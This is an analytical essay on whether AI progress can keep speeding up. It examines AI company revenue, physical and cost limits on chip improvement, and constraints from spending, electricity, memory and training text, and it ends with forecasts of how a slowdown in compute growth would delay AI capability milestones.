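Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Taken alone, these figures are the clearest case of faster-than-exponential growth in any measure connected with paid work.

Todd's breakdown makes the acceleration much less impressive. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, both fairly steadily. Their combined growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Adding two exponentials with different growth rates produces this kind of acceleration temporarily, and even that depended on Anthropic keeping up its pace.

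Anthropic did not sustain its earlier growth rate. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The growth rates in that report imply the following revenue path.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue growth per quarter | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
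| Third quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | 84% on average | 11 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 144% | 35 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 47% | 4.7 times |

A curve fitted to Anthropic's growth in the summer would have shown sharp acceleration. By the autumn, its yearly growth rate was not far above OpenAI's earlier rate. Todd had suggested this might happen once Anthropic caught up, and he had also doubted that there was enough computing power to serve customers if Anthropic kept growing as fast as it had been. One slower quarter doesn't establish a new trend, but it does end Anthropic's run of rising growth rates.

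Even a long, clean revenue series would measure performance only indirectly, because revenue also depends on prices. If a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper in a year, as Altman has written, customers have to buy ten times as much of it to keep revenue level, so revenue can badly understate the growth in work done. Todd gives the example of a coding task that costs $0.30 with AI and $30 with a person, where almost none of the saving appears as revenue for the AI company. Scarcity can instead make revenue overstate the growth in work done. The price of renting AI chips had been falling about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026, and a seller that passes on such a rise earns more for the same work.

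Companies also take time to adopt new technology. Narayanan notes that factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings around it and retrain their workers. If companies take anywhere near as long to reorganise around AI, revenue from AI could keep rising for many years after the models stop improving.

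## How much further can chips improve?

Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, but no other part of AI progress has such clear physical limits. Transistors have almost stopped shrinking and may have stopped getting cheaper. Energy efficiency can probably still improve a hundredfold or more with conventional designs, and thermodynamics would allow far more.

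### Transistors that barely shrink

A label such as "3-nanometre" no longer describes the size of anything on a chip. A transistor's gate is the part that switches the current on and off, and on a 3-nanometre process neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart. This distance, called the gate pitch, used to shrink with every generation. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2026 roadmap of the Belgian research centre imec keeps it at 42 nanometres for several future generations. Another industry roadmap projects 38 nanometres by 2037. Going from 48 to 38 nanometres would fit 26% more transistors along a row, which by itself equals about eight months of progress at the rate of Moore's law.

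IRDS (2016), the chip industry's international roadmap, forecast that the shrinking of transistors would level off around 2024. Design & Reuse reported this more dramatically under the headline *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (CMOS is the standard technology for logic chips). The forecast about size looks roughly right, but CMOS is still in use because designers keep finding other ways to fit more logic into the same area.

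In principle, gates could be much smaller. Estimates of the shortest workable gate range from 0.5 nanometres, the spacing at which silicon's crystal pattern repeats, to about 5 nanometres. One obstacle is leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. In the early 2000s, forecasters expected leakage to take up most of a chip's power within a few years. Based on figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a chip with 80 billion transistors, the number in Nvidia's H100, would leak about 520 watts before doing any work if it used an older type of transistor. Manufacturers later switched to FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon and controls the current better. With one published FinFET design, the same number of transistors would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

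Heat has been harder to avoid. The energy needed to charge a transistor or a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy by three quarters. But at room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. It could theoretically work at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current (10^(36/60)), which is too little for reliable logic. Studies that also count leakage put the most efficient voltage near 0.2 volts, and one concludes that practical chips need at least 0.5. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts, so lowering the voltage to these levels would cut the charging energy by a factor of about two (at 0.5 volts) to twelve (at 0.2 volts).

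### Have transistors stopped getting cheaper?

By one industry estimate, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28-nanometre generation. Asterisk reports that the cost has since risen to levels last seen around 2005. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes two analyses that agree, by Zvi Or-Bach in 2014 and later by Milind Shah of Google. Or-Bach had a commercial reason to think shrinking was finished, because he runs a company that develops stacked chips, but Shah reached the same result independently.

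PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questions the claim in its title by comparing two Nvidia graphics cards. The GK104 chip of 2012 had about 3.5 billion transistors and came in a $499 card. The RTX 4070 of 2023 had about 36 billion and cost $599, so buyers paid roughly an eighth as much per transistor. A card's price also covers memory and profit, which makes it a poor measure of manufacturing cost, but an eightfold fall is hard to explain if the cost per transistor never fell.

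The newest process may also be cheaper than it first seemed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gave a price of $30,000 per wafer, which implied a 30% rise in the cost per transistor. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a report that these wafers cost only 10% to 20% more than the previous generation's. With 15% more transistors on each wafer, the cost per transistor would rise or fall by at most about 4%. That is still a poor result, since each new generation used to make transistors much cheaper.

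Performance per dollar has kept rising anyway, by about 49% a year on Epoch AI's figures. But cheaper chips can't lower the cost of computation indefinitely. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity. Even if the chip were free, the same computation would cost about a tenth as much as before. Getting below that requires cheaper electricity or chips that use less of it.

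### Moving data takes more energy than calculating

Most of the energy goes into moving numbers around, as Ho and colleagues' rough figures for recent chips show.

| Operation | Energy (trillionths of a joule) |
|---|---|
| One calculation with 16-bit numbers | 0.15 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Moving one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 |

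Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Chips save energy by loading a number once and using it many times. This works well in training and when a model serves many users at once, but badly when the model writes a single answer quickly.

Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI chip, can read roughly 20 terabytes a second from its memory. At 5 trillionths of a joule per bit, reading at that rate would take 800 watts, although its newer memory probably needs less.

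Shrinking doesn't help wires the way it helps transistors. The energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire at a given voltage has hardly changed since 2007. Better insulation could reduce it about fourfold at most, which is the gain from replacing the usual silicon dioxide with a vacuum. Spacing the wires further apart would also help, but it makes the chip bigger, so signals have further to travel, and at the H100's clock speed even light travels only 16 centimetres per clock cycle.

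Chips can also improve by moving fewer bits. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a Rubin feature that stores each of a model's parameters as a 3-bit code, which picks one of eight values from a small table shared by a block of 512 parameters. Including the table, this takes 3.125 bits per parameter, about 30% less than common 4-bit formats. The chip still multiplies 8-bit numbers, and the loss of accuracy will depend on how well developers choose the values in the table.

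### The thermodynamic floor

The most distant limit comes from thermodynamics. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, so the computer must give off heat of at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

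1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

(Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.)

For comparison, NVIDIA rates Rubin at up to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit ones. Its power consumption is less certain. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per chip for one version, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives 2,300. NVIDIA's product page lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2,500 watts per chip, including the power for everything else in the data centre. At 2,300 watts, a 16-bit operation takes 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules and a 4-bit operation takes 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Operations use more energy in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

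The gap between Rubin and the floor depends on how many bits an operation has to erase. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very lean circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers would switch about 30 transistors per multiplication.

Reliability also takes energy. If a switch uses energy E, the chance that random heat causes an error is very roughly e^(−E/kT). If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each of its 1.83 billion steps per second, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Keeping errors to one every three months would then take about 60 kT per switch, nearly 90 times the minimum for erasing a bit.

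| What a 4-bit operation has to do | Least energy (joules) | Rubin uses |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 23 million times as much |
| Erase 30 bits | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 760,000 times |
| Switch 30 transistors reliably, at 60 kT each | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8,800 times |
| The same kind of work on the best conventional chip, wires included (central estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 310 times |

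People usually quote the first row, but no useful multiplication erases only one bit. Most of the 23-million-fold gap disappears once the circuit has to be reliable and connected to other components.

### How much efficiency conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI got the figure in the last row by adding up the energy for switching transistors and for charging wires, after choosing a plausible range for each quantity.

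| Quantity in an ideal chip | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per centimetre) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Many random combinations drawn from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency after an adjustment for its longer numbers. The standard deviation was 0.7 powers of ten, or a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold, or about five to ten doublings.

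The ranges are partly guesswork. The number of switches matters most, because it affects both transistors and wires. Nobody knows how much of the circuitry around each multiplier designers can remove. In the H100, that circuitry seems to use about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers.

By this limit, Rubin could improve another 240-fold to 310-fold with 4-bit numbers, depending on its power, which is more than the much older H100 supposedly could. With 16-bit numbers, it could improve another 130-fold to 170-fold. The mismatch arises because Ho and colleagues assumed in their adjustment that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, but on Rubin it takes only about nine times as much. Their estimate is accurate to within about a factor of ten, as they intended.

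Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the recent pace of improvement. If it continued, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take about 16 years and run out around 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 allowing for one standard deviation. Rubin, which came out about four years after the H100, is behind that pace. It does 2.7 to 3.4 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100, compared with 3.8 times on the trend, and only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations.

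A chip's rated arithmetic speed understates what users gain. Ibarra and colleagues compared early results from a Rubin system with results from its immediate predecessor. Rubin generated about twice as much text per megawatt at ordinary speeds and about four times as much at faster ones, partly because of better memory. (Nvidia advertises a tenfold gain, but that compares Rubin with an older system running year-old software.) In manufacturing, however, improvements in scaling, power consumption and cost have "slowed to a crawl", according to *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026).

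### Ways around the limits

Stacking components is the nearest alternative to shrinking them. Today's chips place two complementary types of transistor side by side, and a design called the CFET puts one on top of the other. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports that researchers demonstrated a working device in 2024. According to Wccftech, imec's roadmap puts the first CFET manufacturing process in 2034, and CFETs could eventually increase density by up to 80%, which is less than one doubling. Manufacturers can also stack whole pieces of silicon, as AMD already does and Nvidia plans to do in its next generation. This shortens the wires, but two layers produce twice the heat under the same surface unless each operation uses less energy.

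New materials could allow shorter gates. Silicon conducts poorly when it is only a few atoms thick, but some crystals naturally form layers about 0.7 nanometres thick that should still conduct well, according to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*. A team at Tsinghua University has used such materials to make a single transistor with a 0.34-nanometre gate. A chip needs billions of transistors, and imec's roadmap puts the first commercial use of these materials no earlier than 2043.

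Light is already replacing some electrical links between chips, where the distances are long and copper wastes the most energy. The Rubin platform includes a network switch with optical parts built into the same package, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. Calculating with light is much further off. Laboratory optical switches are extremely fast, but the channels that carry light must be hundreds of nanometres wide, which means far fewer fit on a chip.

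Specialised circuits have already delivered large gains, and Asterisk guesses they might deliver up to another tenfold gain. A more radical version does arithmetic inside the memory, which avoids most data movement. Memristors, components whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them, could do this and may shrink to about a nanometre, but they remain unproven at scale.

Of these approaches, only reversible computing could get below the thermodynamic floor. The floor applies to erasing information, so in theory a circuit that never erases anything could avoid it. Such a circuit charges and discharges its wires gradually and recovers most of the energy. It wastes less energy the slower it runs, so a designer would need many more transistors to do the same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues left reversible computing out of their estimate because it would require a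 substantial redesign of today's chips. It remains a research technology, and no leading AI chip uses it.

### What the brain proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level performance at that power. A single Rubin chip uses as much power as 115 brains. If silicon chips stop improving before they reach human level, something other than thermodynamics would have to be the cause.

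The brain doesn't prove that silicon can match its efficiency. Neurons store and process information in the same place, in three dimensions, with slow signals that need little energy. Engineers can't yet build anything similar at that scale. It is also unclear how the efficiency of chips compares with the brain's. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about three times as many per joule as Rubin does with 4-bit numbers. But guesses about the brain range at least from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At the low end, Rubin is 30 times more efficient. At the high end, the brain is about 330 times more efficient, which is close to the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips.

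The brain's efficiency also isn't evidence that known training methods could learn with as little energy, even on ideal hardware. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on Rubin chips, using 8-bit numbers at full rated speed, would take about 3,700 megawatt-hours, roughly a thousand times as much. This comparison favors the brain a little, because developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, and because the model doesn't start with the results of several hundred million years of evolution.

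The brain isn't an upper limit either. It has to fit inside a skull and get its energy from food, whereas a data centre can use millions of times as much power.

### How many doublings are left?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) that computing is surprisingly close to its ultimate limits. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer could never do more than 10⁵¹ operations per second. Lloyd put the computers of his day about 40 powers of ten below that limit. Closing the gap would take about 133 doublings, or a little over 250 years at one doubling every two years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimated that Moore's law could last at most 600 years, even for a civilisation that spreads through space at the speed of light.

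These are theoretical maximums, so Vinding expects chips to hit practical limits much sooner, and growth to slow well before that. He thinks the fastest growth may already be over. Energy efficiency fits this view, since computations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards.

A limit 133 doublings away matters little for the next few decades, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled only about 63 times since 1900. The five to ten doublings left in conventional chips are a more serious constraint. Vinding also doubts that another technology will be ready when silicon stops improving. The roadmaps partly support this doubt, with gains that used to take a few years now scheduled for the 2030s and 2040s. But progress in computing has often come from replacing a technology before anyone perfected it, as when electronics replaced mechanical calculators.

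Vinding's argument is much stronger against faster-than-exponential growth. If the next doubling took two years and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, hardware would reach Lloyd's limit, 133 doublings away, in just under 20 years. Steady exponential growth would take more than two centuries to get there.

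## Could money, electricity, memory or data stop growth before physics does?

Conventional chips can probably keep improving for another decade or so, but spending on them can't keep growing at its recent pace for that long. If it did, AI computing would absorb all the world's investment by about 2033. Shortages of electricity, chip factories, memory or text could slow progress sooner. So far they seem to have slowed it without stopping it.

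### Spending runs into the size of the economy

Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres will approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026. The biggest buyers have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $126 trillion in 2026 and $158 trillion in 2031, or growth of about 4.7% a year including inflation. The table extends both trends.

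| Year | AI investment, growing 70% a year ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 | 126 | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 2.9 | 138 | 2.1% |
| 2030 | 8.4 | 151 | 5.5% |
| 2032 | 24 | 166 | 15% |
| 2034 | 70 | 182 | 38% |
| 2036 | 202 | 199 | 101% |

AI investment would overtake world output after t years, where (1.7/1.047)^t = 126, so t = ln 126 / ln(1.7/1.047), or about 10. The trend therefore becomes impossible in 2036. In practice it would break down well before then, because AI alone would need about a quarter of world output around 2033, which is as much as the world now puts into investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories.

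These dates don't depend much on the starting figure. Starting from only $500 billion of AI investment today would delay them by less than a year and a half. The growth rates matter more. If AI investment grew 40% a year, it would overtake world output in 2043. AI might also make the economy grow much faster, but even if world output grew 20% a year from now on, investment growing 70% a year would overtake it in 2040.

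Spending by individual companies is growing even faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling every year and has reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion. At that pace it would exceed world output before the end of 2032. Laboratories can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's example, two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total.

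Reaching this limit would slow the growth of computing but not end it. If AI investment grew only as fast as the economy, and chips kept delivering 49% more computation per dollar each year, new computing capacity would grow 1.56-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold now. It would double every 19 months instead of every nine. Even a flat budget would buy more computation each year until chips stop improving, as they eventually will.

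### Who is paying, and with what

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta came to over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and the four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of about 37%. Even this bullish forecast implies that growth is about to slow.

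Together, these four companies no longer bring in enough cash from their operations to cover their capital spending. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the four and Oracle was growing 70% a year while their operating cash grew 23%, and that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. That forecast held up well. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in that quarter than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. All of these companies still make large profits because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, even though the companies have to pay for it up front.

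So the same five companies borrow, and they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Investors have become less comfortable with this. After the third-quarter results, big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The IMF had already warned in October that a reassessment of AI's profitability could "crater" investment, as Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) put it. The Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026) notes that the IMF's growth forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate.

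The laboratories have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's report on the company's third quarter. This equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Google has $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations, though it can pay them from its huge advertising business.

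Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cites nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it arranged when the company's yearly revenue was around $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part, which is repaid last.

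The deal shows that money was available in the first half of 2026, but it is weaker evidence that money would be available in a downturn. Broadcom's income also depends on AI demand, so the borrower and the guarantor could get into trouble together. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, and cites an estimate that meeting demand for data centres by 2030 could take almost $7 trillion. If spending stayed on its trend of 70% growth a year, it would total about $18 trillion between 2027 and 2030. Spending $7 trillion over those four years would mean growth of only about 24% a year.

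A crash would do less lasting damage to computing than to share prices. If investment halved overnight and stayed there, chips improving at 49% a year would bring yearly additions of computing power back to their old level in about 21 months. Existing data centres would also keep running, possibly under new owners who had bought them cheaply. A crash would permanently stop performance from growing only if investors never funded computing again, even as it got cheaper every year.

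### Electricity and places to plug in

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) predicted that power would run short before anything else. It considered a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times larger than the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. By 2030, more efficient chips should cut the power needed by a factor of 4, shorter number formats by a factor of 2, and longer runs by a factor of 3. Dividing 5,000 by 24 leaves roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). American power stations produce 477 GW on average, so the country has enough electricity in total. Delivering 6 GW to one place is the difficulty, since even an aluminium smelter, among the most power-intensive kinds of factory, takes only about 1 GW.

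Data-centre capacity has grown quickly so far. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts "low double-digit" GW for 2027. In 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate for all American AI data centres in 2030 was about 30 GW. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW in 2027, it alone will have capacity equal to 40% of that estimate, three years early. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

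Delays are starting to appear, though. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A site with a finished grid connection and permits is worth far more than undeveloped land, and Anthropic's partners spread their building over five sites partly to get several such connections at once. Local opposition may become a bigger obstacle than engineering. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

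Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as typical for a very large one, and four to five for Meta's Hyperion. At fivefold yearly growth, a tenfold increase in scale takes 1.4 years. If each tenfold increase also added a year of building time, it would take 2.4 years, and growth would drop to about 2.6-fold a year.

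Electricity limits how fast computing can grow, but it is unlikely to stop that growth. Epoch AI estimates that a determined buyer could arrange large new gas or solar supplies within three to five years, and that by 2030 power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips it serves. If the electricity supply stopped growing, chips would still do about 28% more work per watt each year, so computing would double every 2.8 years.

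### Chip factories and memory

The 2024 study named advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as two bottlenecks in chip production. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into a single unit. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said of the current constraint, "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

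His description fits what has happened since. The industry kept growing when memory ran short. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, three times the total a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, 65% more than in the previous quarter. New computing capacity grew about 2.5-fold a year throughout. It might have grown faster with more memory, and demand from users seems to be growing faster than supply. But shortages raise memory prices, which gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

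Epoch AI forecast that chip makers could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling each year, it would pass the equivalent of 100 million H100s in mid-2027 and 500 million by the end of 2028. A single developer would get only part of that stock, so the forecast still looks reasonable and may prove too low.

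### Running out of text

Text is different because building factories can't increase the supply of human writing. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by only about half by 2030. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues projected that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text in size between 2026 and 2032. This would happen slightly earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes the finished models cheaper to run.

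The amount of training text needs to grow only with the square root of compute, because a model and its training text should grow in proportion. Five times as much compute therefore calls for about 2.2 times as much text. When the text runs out, developers can still enlarge the model, but this can lower the loss only so far. In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the model's size and D is the amount of text, a larger model shrinks only the A/N^α term, so the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β.

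Among the inputs, this is the closest to a hard limit, but it applies to text prediction with one method and one body of text. Villalobos and colleagues list three ways past it: text written by AI, knowledge transferred from fields where data are plentiful, and methods that learn more from each word. Epoch AI estimates that video, images and audio might triple the usable data. AI-written text has been partly disappointing, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that it is still not replacing real data in pretraining.

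Reinforcement learning has changed the problem more, because it needs tasks and automatic checks but no new human text. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same text-prediction loss. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, suggests that such training mostly brings out abilities the model had already learned from text. Evidence from 2026 gives this some support, because OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results only after their pretraining loss had fallen a long way. But the same evidence shows that pretraining improved steeply in the first year in which text might have run out. The limit on text probably matters most for work that is hard to check, where developers have neither automatic checks nor much more human writing to use.

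### The 2030 forecast, two years later

Epoch AI's study estimated the largest training run each constraint would allow by 2030. The fourth constraint, latency, comes from calculations that have to happen one after another. Each takes some minimum time, which limits how many can fit into a run of a given length.

| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
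| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which required fourfold growth a year, would probably be possible. A later study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also expected the trends to continue and named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown.

Construction has kept up with the forecast. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, which held the record before SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Running for nine months with 8-bit numbers at 40% of full speed, it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. The target is 15 times higher, or just under four doublings. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site might reach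 the target before the end of 2028.

Actual training runs are harder to track because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the details. The largest publicly known run is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Fivefold growth a year would have brought a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Someone may have done a run that size in private, or developers may have chosen to spend their compute on reinforcement learning, experiments and customers. Either way, Epoch AI's forecast was about what is possible, and so far no physical limit has contradicted it.

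The expert panel for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every five years, was less optimistic in November 2026. It concluded that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and more computation per answer (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). According to Constantin, the panel also finds computing for frontier models too expensive and AI "not yet paying its way".

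Another Stanford report from the same year, HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), seems to contradict this. It says that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating, and cites a coding test on which scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. That rise rules out a plateau at 60%, but it can't show acceleration because scores are capped at 100%. The two reports are compatible if inputs have become harder to expand while better methods keep raising performance. The AI100 panel itself expects the next five years to surprise people as much as the last five, if the pace holds.

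### How long would a slowdown delay things?

Whitfill and colleagues give the most explicit estimate, using a rule that ties the growth rate of time horizons to that of compute. They base the rule on the steady growth of both from 2019 to 2025, and assume that algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute.

If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. One prediction of the model was tested on two families of openly available models, each built with the same methods at several sizes. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

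OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Using those projections moves the forecast date at which models complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower compute growth.

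The forecast dates already look too late. METR's time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as in the forecast's data, although compute growth has not doubled. At that rate, a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026 would reach 160 hours, a month of work, in spring 2027, before any slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. Something besides compute must have sped up, most likely reinforcement learning and AI's help with research, the second of which the model omits by design.

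Its rule could still hold from the new starting point, in which case halving the growth of compute would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about seven. *Slowdown After 2028* projects a larger slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Matching the progress of the six or so years after ChatGPT might then take another 20 to 25 years. People living through the first few years of that slowdown might well mistake it for a hard limit.

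## If chips stopped improving, would machine performance stop too?

Machine performance would probably keep improving for many years, at least. For it to stop, five sources of improvement would all have to stop helping for good: better chips, more chips, better algorithms, better data and more computation spent on each task. If chips alone stopped improving, progress would slow a little at first, and much more once budgets could no longer grow quickly.

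Evidence that one source is running out is therefore evidence for a slowdown. If each of the five sources had an even chance of running out by 2040, independently of the others, the chance that all five would run out would be one in 32. In reality they are connected, because the same investors pay for the chips, the researchers and the data. A loss of funding or a worldwide ban could stop several at once, but people could reverse either.

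If the hardware, the budget and the time per task all stayed fixed, performance would have a ceiling. A computer with limited memory can run only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best at a given job. We can't tell from this argument how much better that program is than today's.

### Freezing one source at a time

In the earlier example, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Better algorithms contribute a factor of 3, higher spending 3.5 and better price-performance about 1.4. The table shows the growth that remains as these sources are removed one after another.

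| What stops | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 times | 3.1 months | 760,000 times |
| Gains in price-performance | 10.5 times | 3.5 months | 130,000 times |
| All growth in training compute | 3 times | 7.6 months | 240 times |
| All growth in training compute, and the algorithmic gains that depend on scale | at most 1.7 times | at least 16 months | at most 13 times |

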